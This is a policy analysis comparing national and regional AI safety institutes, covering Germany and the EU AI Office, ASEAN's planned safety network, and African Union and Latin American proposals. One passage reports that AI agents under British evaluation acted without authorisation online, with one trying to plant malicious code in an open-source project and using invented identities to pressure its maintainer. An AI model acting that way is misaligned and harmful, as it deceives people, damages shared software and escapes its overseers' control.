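Pralle and colleagues give a legal reason for having a national institute alongside the AI Office. Under EU law, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The AI Office supervises how general-purpose model providers meet their duties for the Union as a whole. The AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's effect on the Union market and by harm that can spread widely through the products built on the model. A danger that mainly threatens one country may not meet that definition, and even if it does, the Office has no duty to work out how exposed that country is.

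Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in an old type of control software that almost no one except German waterworks still uses. The AI Office could measure the model's general hacking ability and conclude that the provider had met its obligations. Someone would discover the danger only if they knew what software the waterworks run and how well they protect it, which a government is likely to keep secret, even from its neighbours. The BSI could warn the operators whether or not the provider had broken any rule.

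A national institute also writes for different readers than the AI Office does. Bitkom wants it to send regular reports on frontier AI to the chancellery, the National Security Council and the digital, interior and defence ministries, and eventually to have access to classified material. The AI Office works for the Commission, and much of what it learns about a model concerns whether a company is complying with the law, whereas a defence minister needs to know what an enemy could do with the model.

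Specialised models may be another gap. Pralle and colleagues mention genome language models, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Such a model might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, and a model that works only with genetic sequences could well fall outside that class. The AI Office would then have no right to evaluate it under those rules. A national institute could still study it, unless the government had copied the EU's definition into the institute's mandate.

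The genome model gives a good reason to test more kinds of models, but a weaker reason to test them nationally. A pathogen would spread beyond Germany, and every EU country would want the same information about the model. The EU could close this gap by widening the Office's mandate, or neighbouring states could have a shared laboratory do the tests. The waterworks make a better case for a national body because the relevant facts differ from country to country.

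Even there, the argument shows only that each state needs people who can apply test results to its own systems, not that each needs to run the tests. A model's ability to find flaws in software is the same in Berlin as in Paris, so one good laboratory could measure it for both countries. A state might still want its own laboratory if it doubts that others will tell it everything. Pralle and colleagues point out that, until the German institute builds up its capacity, Germany depends heavily on what partner institutions abroad choose to share.

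Mythos is an early test of whether a national institute reduces that dependence. The British institute tested the model's cyber capabilities and published its findings. In late October 2026, almost two months after AISI Deutschland opened, the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not run its own tests, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*. AISI Deutschland has a mandate to test such models but has not yet had access to Mythos. The British institute also had a three-year head start.

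### Would 27 institutes duplicate each other?

If national security is a reason for Germany to have an institute, it is a reason for every other member state too. The British institute has more than 250 staff, according to Bitkom. Twenty-seven institutes of that size would need about 6,750 people, many of them from a field where governments already struggle to recruit. The institutes would also all ask the same few developers for access.

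More laboratories would also make accidents more likely. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Wählisch reports that one tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and wasn't actively monitoring it. It later discovered and disclosed the problem. Its team was one of the most experienced in the world, and a dozen new teams learning to run such tests would probably make more mistakes.

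Different institutes may also reach different conclusions. If the French institute judged a model's safeguards adequate and the German one did not, the developer would cite the French assessment. Wählisch expects overlapping research, competing assessments and confusion about who must respond to a serious threat unless Germany divides the work clearly. Some supporters of a German institute share this concern. Kevin Baum of DFKI, who helped write a plan for one, warns in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* against just building another centre and adding to the fragmentation. He wants an umbrella structure that connects researchers, companies, standards bodies and the existing authorities.

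The German government replies that its institute will complement the EU's rules and not duplicate them. The institute evaluates models and cooperates with other scientists, but it does not enforce the AI Act, which is the job of the AI Office and the national market surveillance authorities. The digital ministry says the institute is already exchanging information with the AI Office and with its French and British counterparts.

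This reply addresses duplicated powers but not duplicated tests. The AI Office also evaluates frontier models, and it does little to help a developer that receives two similar requests if only one comes from a regulator. A written agreement on who tests what would be a better reply. In September, Wählisch still listed this among the decisions Germany had to make.

The objection is weaker in practice, however, because nobody is proposing 27 large institutes. In June 2026, Bitkom listed nine countries that already had one, and France was the only EU member among them. Two or three national institutes could usefully check each other's work and the Office's. The more likely danger is that they would compete with the Office for staff. Bitkom wants a German institute on the British scale, which would be about six times as large as the Office's AI Safety unit. If it recruited some of the unit's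 best testers, Germany would gain expertise by weakening the body that also serves the other 26 member states.

An institute without regulatory duties could be European rather than national, as some of the AI Office's critics have proposed. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argued that the Office was not really a safety institute, because the Commission had added that role to a body designed to enforce the AI Act. More than 100 days after its launch, the Office still had no head for its AI Safety unit, whereas the British team had recruited well-known researchers in its first 81 days. The Office's unit has since grown, so the criticism of its staffing is out of date. The Centre suggested leaving the Office to enforce the law and giving the scientific work to a new institution, possibly a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the shared physics laboratory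 near Geneva.

### What member states without an institute rely on

Most EU countries have no national institute like those in France and Germany. They rely mainly on the AI Office to oversee frontier models and on their own market surveillance authorities to oversee local companies' products. Neither the Office nor these authorities are responsible for advising governments such as Malta's or Estonia's on how a new model might affect their power grids or banks, so that work falls to whatever cybersecurity staff each country already has.

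The Commission publishes so little about its tests that these staff get their most detailed public evidence from the British institute, which is outside the EU.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, may become another source of access to models. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that ENISA would receive access to Mythos, although the agency could not comment when The Decoder asked, according to *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. If the report was right, an agency serving all member states was due to get a model that the German government could not obtain at first. Germany has since promised to secure access to the world's leading models and to work more closely with France and Canada, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor*. A country of one or two million people has much less than Germany to offer a developer in return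 for access, and would probably do better to ask through ENISA or the AI Office than on its own.

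## The ASEAN AI Safety Network: voluntary coordination with a secretariat

Small EU countries can take their questions to the EU's AI Office, but Southeast Asian governments have no such body. Eleven of them belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which works by agreement among its members and doesn't regulate companies. In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders chose a regional network, the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE), with a planned secretariat in Kuala Lumpur and no laboratory. Nine months later, ASEAN had still not formally established the network.

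### From a Malaysian project to a leaders' declaration

Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025 and made the network one of its economic priorities. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed it in Bangkok that January. Malaysia's digital ministry then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a statement from MyDIGITAL, the government agency that hosted the work. ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on the network at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten participating countries. Timor-Leste, the eleventh member, joined ASEAN at the same summit.

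The declaration left the digital ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it, and made Malaysia responsible for bringing them a formal proposal, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) described plans for a secretariat to run the network and a Governing Council of senior ASEAN officials to set its direction.

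The ministers met again in Hanoi in January 2026. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced afterwards that they had endorsed the leaders' declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). The ministers' own statement, ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), doesn't mention a secretariat, a council or a budget. It names the network once, as an example of the "supporting mechanisms" for cooperation on AI. The evidence that the ministers decided on the secretariat is therefore mainly Malaysia's account, and it is unclear whether they approved the rest of the plan.

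### Is the network operating?

The launch date has slipped by most of a year. In August 2025 ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, looked forward to the network's formal establishment "by early 2026" (Kao 2025, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). Gobind gave a similar date for the headquarters that October, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). On 18 July 2026 Kao repeated much of his earlier passage in Shanghai, but promised formal establishment "within this year" (Kao 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*).

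The network was therefore not fully operating in July 2026. The leaders' summit in the Philippines that November was an obvious occasion to launch it, but it is unclear whether the leaders did so. ASEAN doesn't appear to have published a staff number, budget or work programme. The delay isn't unusual, since Germany took more than two years to act on its promise at the Seoul summit and didn't need to consult other countries.

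ASEAN's chair changes every year, which may be a bigger problem. The Philippines, which followed Malaysia, concentrated on helping small businesses use AI. Singapore, the next chair, plans to promote shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). Neither country has made the network its main AI project, though neither opposes it. Gobind has argued for turning conversations about AI safety into a lasting institution, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. A permanent secretariat would serve that purpose well because its staff would stay when the chair changed. Until it opens, the network depends on each chair's priorities.

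### What the network may do, and who decides

The declaration lets the network share knowledge, coordinate research, train people and help members develop safeguards. CADE describes the network as voluntary, non-binding and respectful of national sovereignty. It can't demand information from a developer, inspect a model or require a member to change its rules.

The network supports two existing ASEAN bodies: the Working Group on AI Governance, which brings together AI policy officials, and the Digital Senior Officials' Meeting, which handles digital policy below the level of ministers. The Hanoi declaration puts the working group in the lead on AI, so the secretariat would prepare material for governments to decide on. Civil society groups, universities and companies may take part as partners and could bring expertise that many ministries lack, although the planned Governing Council would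 consist of officials.

CADE's list of functions does not include model testing. The Hanoi declaration also gives ASEAN's work on AI a broader purpose than safety, including advice on building AI infrastructure, practical uses of AI, and "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision. A secretariat with a few staff could easily spend most of its time on these subjects.

### How one proposal would become national practice

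The secretariat might want a common form for reporting AI incidents. For example, a bank's chatbot in Thailand might start sending customers to a fraudulent website, while banks in Vietnam and Indonesia use the same underlying model. If all three countries recorded the model, its version, the fault and the harm in the same way, officials could see that they shared a problem. Singapore would probably be sympathetic. Its senior minister of state for digital development, Tan Kiat How, argued in September 2026 that countries with different regulations could still agree on incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

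ASEAN has not published detailed rules for the network, but the planned structure suggests a likely route. The secretariat would draft the form with help from companies and researchers, and the Governing Council would decide whether the project is worth pursuing. The Working Group on AI Governance would then negotiate the wording. If the group agrees, the senior officials would review the text and pass it to the digital ministers for adoption.

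ASEAN bodies decide by consensus, so one government can delay the form at any of these meetings. A country that hopes to attract a developer's data centre might not want the form to name that developer. A government that uses AI in policing might want to leave out incidents involving state agencies. The other members could wait, but they would probably make the disputed questions optional instead, because then every government could claim success. Consensus is therefore more likely to weaken the form than to block it.

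Members do not have to use the form, even after the ministers adopt it. To use it, a government must choose an agency to receive reports and decide whether companies have to file them, which may require a new law. Perhaps four countries would send reports regularly. If the other seven sent none, the secretariat could not tell whether nothing had gone wrong there or nobody was looking.

ASEAN's experience with cybersecurity is more encouraging. Its regional computer emergency response team, which helps members exchange information about cyberattacks, is fully operational and has connected every member to its sharing platform, according to Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026). ASEAN managed this even though it decides by consensus, and an AI incident form might use the same platform. But being connected doesn't oblige a country to report anything, and a cyberattack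 is easier to recognise than bad advice from a model. It also helps if every country has a team to handle the reports, and few ASEAN members have one for AI.

### An uneven starting point

Singapore already has an AISI that tests models and belongs to the international network. Most other ASEAN members have no equivalent. Malaysia is one of the few ASEAN countries with a dedicated AI body, the National AI Office, according to Khazanah Research Institute's *Malaysia's role in AI safety in Southeast Asia*. That office leads on policy and innovation and has set up working groups on subjects such as AI safety, but it is not a testing laboratory. Cambodia is at a much earlier stage. In January 2026 its minister of posts and telecommunications agreed with Japan to cooperate on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) for Khmer, the national language, according to The Nation's *Japan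 backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative*.

Brookings' *AI safety governance the Southeast Asian way* (2025) treats this unevenness as a reason to coordinate, because the more advanced countries' experience can help the region align its approaches and build skills. The countries with the least capacity have the most to gain. Without buying computing power, a ministry with two people working on AI could use a neighbour's incident-reporting form, send someone to a training course and find out whom to call about a suspicious model.

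Singapore gains less technical help, since it would mostly be providing it, but its methods could become the region's normal practice, which would suit Singaporean companies that sell to neighbouring countries. Singapore would also hear sooner about faults that appear elsewhere first. Malaysia gains standing as the host, and the network fits its aim of becoming an "AI nation" by 2030, which Gonzalez describes in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*. These modest benefits give Singapore and Malaysia more reason to send experts to meetings than to pay for a large organisation.

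### The argument over weak commitments

Critics objected to ASEAN's voluntary rules on AI before the network existed. ASEAN published a guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI in January 2025. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* points out that both versions offer recommendations with no means of enforcement. Trajano (2025) argues that ASEAN should begin to consider binding rules because people already use AI to cause harm, for example by making deepfakes during elections. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) traces the weakness to ASEAN's habits of consensus and non-interference in members' affairs, and proposes a binding regional agreement as a safety net for countries at different levels of readiness.

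Supporters of the network reply that a voluntary body can include everyone. MyDIGITAL stresses that members at every stage of development can take part. Gonzalez reports that Adrian Marcellus, the agency's chief executive, also hopes their combined influence will give them a "better voice on the global stage". Negotiations over binding duties might have lasted for years and left out the countries that most need help, whereas the leaders adopted the declaration only nine months after the ministers endorsed the project.

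Governments agreed to the declaration quickly because it was voluntary and required so little of them, but they then missed the date they had set for establishing the network. The voluntary approach doesn't seem to have helped them act faster.

ASEAN can also make binding agreements when its members want them. By July 2026 it had finished negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which was due for signing that November. Kao described the agreement, which covers cooperation on AI among other subjects, as legally binding and region-wide. Binding agreements are easier to reach on trade, because each country gets access to the others' markets in return for opening its own. With AI safety, a country that accepts strict duties takes on the burden at once, while much of the benefit goes to its neighbours.

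The critics are right that the network can't compel anyone to act, but a binding treaty would help only if the countries that mattered most joined it and had officials who could apply it. Modern Diplomacy cites ASEAN's 2002 agreement on smoke from forest and land fires as an example of binding rules, but Indonesia, the source of much of the smoke, did not ratify it until 2014. An AI treaty could have the same problem if the country with the most data centres stayed outside.

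### No laboratory and no settled budget

The network's lack of testing capacity is a more practical weakness. It can circulate test results but can't produce them, so it depends on what Singapore or institutes outside the region are willing to share. Singapore's institute works for Singapore, and a voluntary declaration doesn't oblige it to test a model that Laos is worried about. Japan's institute also planned from the start to use partners' tests, but it can negotiate with those partners on behalf of one government.

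Funding will largely determine whether this changes. If Malaysia pays most of the bill, other members will get a cheap service, but Malaysia will have a strong say in the secretariat's staff and priorities. Equal contributions would be fairer in one sense, but each would have to be small enough for the poorest member to afford. On such a budget, a secretariat could organise courses and keep a database of incidents, but it could hardly hire a team to test frontier models. The remaining option is money from outside the region, and several governments are keen to offer help.

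### Partners with their own plans

The United States, Japan and China all want to work with ASEAN on AI. In October 2024 ASEAN and American leaders agreed on a joint statement on safe and trustworthy AI (ASEAN, 2024). ASEAN and Japan's *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) covers the same subject. In July 2026 Kao called for closer coordination with China on standards, training, data and "safety norms". Malaysia, the network's intended host, asked that November for more cooperation between ASEAN and China on AI safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

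Japan presents its offer as an alternative to those of the United States and China. According to The Nation, Japan promises to help build models suited to each country's language and culture, while those two countries are promoting ready-made systems. Yoshimasa Hayashi, the Japanese minister who proposed the joint statement, said many countries in the region were worried about relying too heavily on foreign systems. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development* describes the partnership as a way to resist domination by more technologically advanced countries.

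A poor secretariat is better off with three rich partners than with none, because they could pay for training and research that members won't fund, and competition between them may improve the terms. But each may bring its own methods. If Japanese experts train officials in Cambodia and Chinese experts train officials in Laos, the two ministries may end up with test results they can't compare, which is the problem the network is supposed to solve. The secretariat could reduce this risk by agreeing on a common method before it accepts money for courses.

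A conflict of interest would be harder to avoid, because many of the models that Southeast Asians use come from American and Chinese companies. A secretariat that relied on the US or Chinese government for its budget might hesitate to publish unfavorable findings about that country's models, and members that received help from the other government might distrust favorable ones. ASEAN's habit of working with all sides offers some protection, as long as no single partner pays for the core staff.

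### Can policy documents show that flexible cooperation works?

*Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), a report from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, is the most ambitious defence of ASEAN's approach. It analyses 327 policy documents from ASEAN, the African Union, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the G20 group of large economies, and concludes that these forums are taking a "third path" outside the rivalry between the great powers. They begin with shared practical problems, such as education or adapting to climate change, and let each country choose its own means.

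Two of the report's claims bear directly on the network. The first is "functional equivalence", the idea that different mechanisms can achieve the same result. For example, the report suggests that ASEAN's voluntary standards and the EU's legal requirements can be equivalent in reducing algorithmic bias, where a system treats some groups unfairly. The second is that teaching officials and companies how to comply works better than punishment where there is little capacity to enforce rules.

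Documents are good evidence of what governments have agreed to and how they describe their aims. In an earlier Cambridge analysis, Turobov (2025) used 85 ASEAN documents and public communiqués from 2017 to 2024 to argue that the region was patiently building influence through governance, although it had no leading AI company. Texts can at least partly support this claim because influence over international rules often begins with proposals and shared language.

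Official texts can't show that voluntary standards reduce bias. To test that, researchers would need to compare similar systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in Malaysia and an EU country, and measure how each treats different groups before and after the rules took effect. Official texts also make cooperation look smoother than it is, because governments that negotiate by consensus leave out whatever they could not agree on. A collection of documents ending in December 2025 would have made the network look like a success, with a leaders' declaration, a host country and a launch date, but the network did not launch on that date.

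The choice of forums is also a problem. The United States and China both belong to APEC and the G20, so documents from those groups are weak evidence of a path outside the US-China rivalry. ASEAN and the African Union fit the argument better because neither country is a member.

The claim about training is more plausible, but it applies to only some companies. A Malaysian hospital that misuses a diagnostic tool may not know how to check it, and a course could help more than a fine. Developers of frontier models already know how to test their systems, and training a small country's officials gives these developers no reason to share the results.

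## Africa and Latin America: regional plans where few national institutes exist

ASEAN's network can draw on Singapore, which tests models itself. The African Union (AU), with 55 member states, had no such member in August 2025, when *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) reported that the continent had no dedicated AI safety institute. Latin American ministers also meet to discuss AI, but they have no obvious organisation to carry out their agreements.

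A regional institute in Africa or Latin America would open before most of the national institutes it could complement. It might do work that no country in the region can do yet, or it might give governments a reason to delay developing the ability to do that work themselves.

### The African Union's strategy

The AU approved its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. The strategy is mainly a plan for using AI to develop African economies, and safety is one of its 15 areas for action. According to Segun and colleagues, the AU asks governments in that area to write flexible rules for advanced AI. It also calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security and an expert group on how AI affects peace and security. The AU has since appointed the experts. These measures could all be useful, but none of them provides the capacity to test AI models.

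Most of the work falls to national governments, which are at very different stages. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) lists 13 countries with a national AI strategy, 14 that are drafting one and 23 with no data available. The AU also wants each member to have an independent institution that can enforce AI rules. No such institution existed in April 2026, according to the paper.

The AU cannot make its members do any of this. It planned to spend 2025 and 2026 on governance and training, and to begin its main AI projects only in 2028, according to the news site Science Africa. Segun and colleagues welcome the strategy but think it puts too little emphasis on technical measures, such as systems that detect misinformation.

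### What the figure of 26.8% measures

Segun and colleagues also report that only 26.8% of the African countries measured (11 of 41) showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries. Its researchers counted a country as active if they found at least one of three kinds of evidence: government frameworks, such as a law or strategy; government actions; or work by others, such as universities and civil society groups. Only Kenya had evidence of all three.

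The test was easy to pass. Kenya's evidence includes a passage in its Digital Masterplan saying that the country should know AI systems work safely before it deploys them widely. That policy is sensible, but a country can adopt it without having anyone who can check a system. The share of African states that could evaluate a model was therefore probably much lower than 26.8%.

The figure is also old. The index uses data collected between November 2021 and November 2023, before South Africa published a draft AI policy framework and the AU adopted its strategy. It also leaves out 14 states, about a quarter of the AU's members. If none of them had been active, the share would have been 20%. The index is good evidence that most African governments had barely begun in 2023, but it can't show how many have begun since.

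These governments can build on existing laws and institutions. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. Some countries also have teams that respond to computer attacks. A working data protection authority could receive reports about faulty AI systems, even if nobody there can test them.

### A working group, then a task force

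The Africa AI Council is one possible home for a regional body. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries that promotes digital development, came up with the idea, and African leaders endorsed it at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. Lacina Koné, the alliance's director general, wants the Council to help African countries use AI to transform their economies. Safety was not prominent in the plan, and Segun and colleagues found little about it in the summit's declaration.

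A month after the summit, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) proposed in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that the Council address safety in two steps. It would first convene a temporary working group of African experts who already study the subject. The group would draft a common African position on AI risks, advise the Council and represent it abroad. The Council would then create a permanent task force to check whether models used in Africa meet safety standards and to research how AI risks appear in particular countries. Wiaterek and colleagues suggest building on existing groups, such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute.

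The task force would also help countries set up their own AI safety units. As these units became able to run local evaluations, the task force would gradually become a forum where they exchange methods. Wiaterek and colleagues therefore see the regional body partly as a temporary substitute for national ones.

The main arguments for a shared regional group are speed and cost. Plans for national AI governance often run to 12 or 24 months, or longer, while AI models keep improving. A shared group could start sooner and would need fewer experts than dozens of national teams.

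The argument from speed works well for the working group, which needs little more than a host and a few willing experts. It is less convincing for the task force, because forty governments would have to agree on where to put it, who pays and what it may do. ASEAN's eleven members missed their own launch date with a less demanding plan. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues still described the task force only as something people had called for.

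### The proposed African institute

Segun and colleagues propose a full African AI safety institute. Wiaterek and Abungu are among their co-authors, so the two proposals are better understood as stages of one argument than as independent support for a regional body.

The institute is part of a five-point plan. The other points are a human-rights-based approach to AI rules, public education about AI, an early-warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, and an annual AU forum on AI safety and security. The early-warning system would come with tests in at least 25 African languages, because existing models often perform worse in them than in English. The forum, with an initial mandate of ten years, would publish a yearly report on incidents and gaps in the rules, draft model regulations and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 AU members.

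The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study the risks of AI in the region and propose policies. It would work with universities and civil society groups, and set up local teams for particular problems, such as attempts to manipulate public opinion. It would also try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.

Starting with African models is practical because their developers are nearby, may welcome free testing and cannot easily ignore a continental institute. But Segun and colleagues worry mainly about dependence on American and Chinese systems. Testing only local models would miss most of what worries them, so the institute's value depends heavily on whether it gets the computing power and access to test foreign ones.

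The plan doesn't name a host, a budget or a legal form for the institute. A regional institute is most likely to fail over these questions, and the AU and Smart Africa could answer them quite differently.

### What has opened since

On 28 September 2025, the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, where several people who wrote the plan work, launched a smaller project, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The Hub is a research laboratory at the university that is meant to bring African views and knowledge into international debates on AI safety (AI4D, 2025, *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*). A multi-year grant funds it, according to the Global Center on AI Governance.

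The African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS), a think tank in Nairobi, has also launched an AI institute. The institute offers to help AU members write national AI policies and develop AI tools for farming, health care and education, according to the news site iAfrica. Science Africa reports that it also plans to form expert groups on AI risks. Like the EU's AI Office, it would both promote AI and examine its dangers, but it has no legal powers.

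Unlike both of these, Eswatini's new standards centre has the backing of a national authority, although Tombe and Kilungu had no data on a national AI strategy for Eswatini and 22 other countries. A small state can apparently begin practical work before it publishes a strategy.

None of these bodies is the institute that Segun and colleagues proposed. The Hub comes closest in subject, but African governments did not create it and are not obliged to use its findings. A later institute could still draw its staff and methods from the Hub, much as Singapore built its AISI on an existing university centre.

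### Would a regional body replace national capacity or delay it?

Wiaterek and colleagues say a regional task force would give countries time to develop their own strategies, but governments might use that time badly. A finance minister who already contributes to a regional institute may see no need to hire AI specialists at home. Donors may prefer one large grant to a regional body over twenty small ones to ministries because one grant is easier to manage. If the regional body pays better, the few specialists a country has will want to work there.

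Tombe and Kilungu, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, put national institutions first. They argue that AI harms people in particular places, and that those people need a state strong enough to enforce the rules and willing to obey them itself. They also accept regional institutions and want the AU to support its members.

In their main examples, they blame the state itself. In June 2024, Kenyans protested against a bill that would have raised taxes on everyday goods. Some fought it with AI tools, such as a chatbot that explained it clause by clause. But networks of accounts, many of them new, spread pro-government hashtags and AI-generated pictures of protesters waving Russian flags. In Ethiopia, a former state minister posted an AI-generated video in 2025 that urged the country to acquire the Eritrean port of Assab. Other AI-generated videos showed Ethiopian warships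 and troops taking over the port.

Tombe and Kilungu want oversight bodies that are independent of the state, because a government is unlikely to investigate its own propaganda. Kenya's AI task force and the national AI councils in Egypt and Zambia don't qualify, because they belong to the government and have limited mandates. Where a new body would cost too much, Tombe and Kilungu suggest giving an existing institution the independence to provide oversight.

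Unlike an AI safety institute, an oversight body investigates how people and governments use AI and can act on complaints. A regional institute might have measured how easily a model produces fake pictures of protesters, but it could not have ordered anybody in Nairobi to stop posting them. Kenya would need its own oversight body even if Africa had an excellent regional institute.

A regional institute wouldn't depend on the Ethiopian government alone for its money, so it might be able to publish a study of a case like the Assab videos more safely than an Ethiopian agency. But if the member governments appointed its board, several of them might prefer that it stay out of politics altogether.

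Other tasks are easier to share. Segun and colleagues warn that a credit-scoring system may shut people out of loans if it ignores informal work, which is how many Africans earn a living. If a regional institute found this fault in a widely used system, one careful test could serve Zambia, Malawi and Tanzania. Somebody in each country would still have to find out which lenders used the system and make them change it. A regulator with a suitable law and one person who understood the report could do that, but in a country without such a person, the report would probably change nothing.

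Europe offers some evidence on whether a regional body discourages countries from setting up their own institutes. The EU's AI Office did not stop France and Germany, which both set up institutes after it opened. Most smaller EU countries have not followed, but they might not have built institutes without the Office either. African countries have less money than almost all of these smaller EU countries.

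The danger of delay therefore depends on the country. The index found no activity in 30 African countries, and in most of these a regional body would delay little because few national efforts were planned. Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa already have policies and specialists, so they have more to lose if money and people move to a regional institute. They would also be the most attractive countries for such an institute to recruit from.

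A few rules could reduce the danger. Each member could be required to name and pay at least one official whose job is to receive and use the institute's findings. National staff could work at the institute for two or three years before returning home. The founding agreement should also set a date for reviewing which tasks national units can take over. Organisations seldom give up staff and budgets without a deadline, though Wiaterek and colleagues expect the task force to turn into a forum "naturally".

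### Latin America: declarations without a host

Latin American cooperation on AI consists mostly of ministerial meetings. Ministers and officials met in Santiago in 2023 and in Montevideo in 2024, when 20 countries attended a summit on the ethics of AI. In Montevideo they approved a declaration and a roadmap for the following year, and agreed to meet annually to review progress. In Cartagena, 17 countries adopted a separate declaration on responsible AI.

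The roadmap is more practical than the declarations, but Levy Daniel (2025) points out in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* that it doesn't address AI safety. National laws did little to address it either. In February 2025, Peru was the only country in the region with an AI law, and that law stated aims without concrete measures to achieve them. Brazil's Senate had approved a much more detailed bill, with a section on safety. Many other bills borrowed the EU's approach of sorting AI systems by risk but were vague about what developers should do.

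Levy Daniel argues that regional meetings could give these countries a common understanding of AI safety, based on harms people there already experience. She also supports regional AI safety institutes, because countries with few resources could share one and take part in international discussions through it. Here she follows a September 2024 article in *Foreign Policy* by Rumman Chowdhury, an American data scientist. Segun and colleagues cite the same article as a call for an African institute. Levy Daniel thinks the existing ministerial meetings would be a good place to start.

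But a series of meetings can't employ testers or sign a contract with a developer. An institute needs a legal host, and Latin America has several candidates, each with a serious weakness. The UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (CEPAL, from its Spanish initials) has economists and a wide membership, but it advises governments and can't bind them. Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, has only a handful of members, and two of them disagree about regulating AI. According to Levy Daniel, Brazil favours it, while Argentina's government has discouraged it to attract investors. The Organization of American States includes nearly the whole region but also the United States, home to most of the companies whose models the institute would test.

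### What experts told the Geneva Graduate Institute researchers

The most direct evidence on Latin American views comes from *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, an applied research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute published in July 2026. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues studied whether informal diplomacy, which brings companies, researchers and civil society groups into talks alongside governments, could help reduce catastrophic risks from AI. They reviewed published research and interviewed and surveyed diplomats, officials, technical experts, academics and others. They focused on Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay and used the AU as a comparison.

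The seventeen people who answered the general survey considered training, incident reporting and shared categories of risk the most feasible kinds of cooperation. They considered sharing computing power and details about advanced models the least feasible. The survey didn't rank any of these against binding agreements. Ebner and colleagues thought binding regional agreements were unlikely soon, based on their work on Latin America, where interviewees pointed to political divisions and worries about sovereignty.

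The survey may not be a good guide to choosing between a regional network and a regional laboratory, because its respondents were judging cooperation in general. The results seem to favour a network, which can organise training and agree on a reporting form, over a laboratory, which needs computing power and access to models. But respondents may have been thinking of American and Chinese companies that refuse to reveal how their models work, rather than of Uruguay and Colombia renting computing time together. Sharing computing time is much easier because neither country would give away a commercial secret.

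Latin American respondents split almost evenly between CEPAL and Mercosur when asked who should lead regional work on AI. Of those surveyed, 77.8% considered the lack of a regional framework a constraint, and 55.6% rated the chance that AI standards would converge within two or three years at only 2 out of 5. These percentages are limited evidence because probably only nine people answered. All the Latin American figures are multiples of one ninth, so 77.8% would mean seven people and 55.6% would mean five.

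Interviewees gave reasons for some of the pessimism. They said progress depended more on elections and ideological conflict than on technical readiness. They also thought that none of the region's smaller alliances had the membership or political weight to pass something like the EU's AI Act. One saw an advantage in having no regional framework, since countries keep more flexibility without one. Another doubted that the region would ever coordinate its rules and wanted the UN to take over.

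The same respondents were unenthusiastic about informal diplomacy, the remedy Ebner and colleagues recommend. Four of what appear to be nine respondents rated its effectiveness at 1 or 2 out of 5. One interviewee defended it as a way to learn practical details that officials drafting a regulation might have missed. Ebner and colleagues propose starting with non-binding principles and regional talks, then adding audit standards and monitoring. Their survey is too small to show that this will work, but the proposal is consistent with Latin American governments having so far agreed only to declarations and a roadmap.

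Ebner and colleagues also present the AU as an example for Latin America. The AU has a continental strategy that nearly every African government can refer to, and Latin America has nothing as widely shared. But they struggled to recruit African experts, and some who had agreed to an interview cancelled at the last minute. Their favourable view of the AU therefore rests mainly on its announcements. At the time of writing, the AU had produced a strategy and an advisory group but no institute.

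### Hosts, money and elections

Africa has an advantage in having organisations willing to take up AI safety. The AU has authority from its strategy and more members than Smart Africa's Council, but the Council may move faster because it already works with companies and research groups. The Council was founded to promote AI industries, so its supporters would have to ensure that it doesn't neglect safety. If the AU and Smart Africa each set up their own body, they would compete for the same small group of experts.

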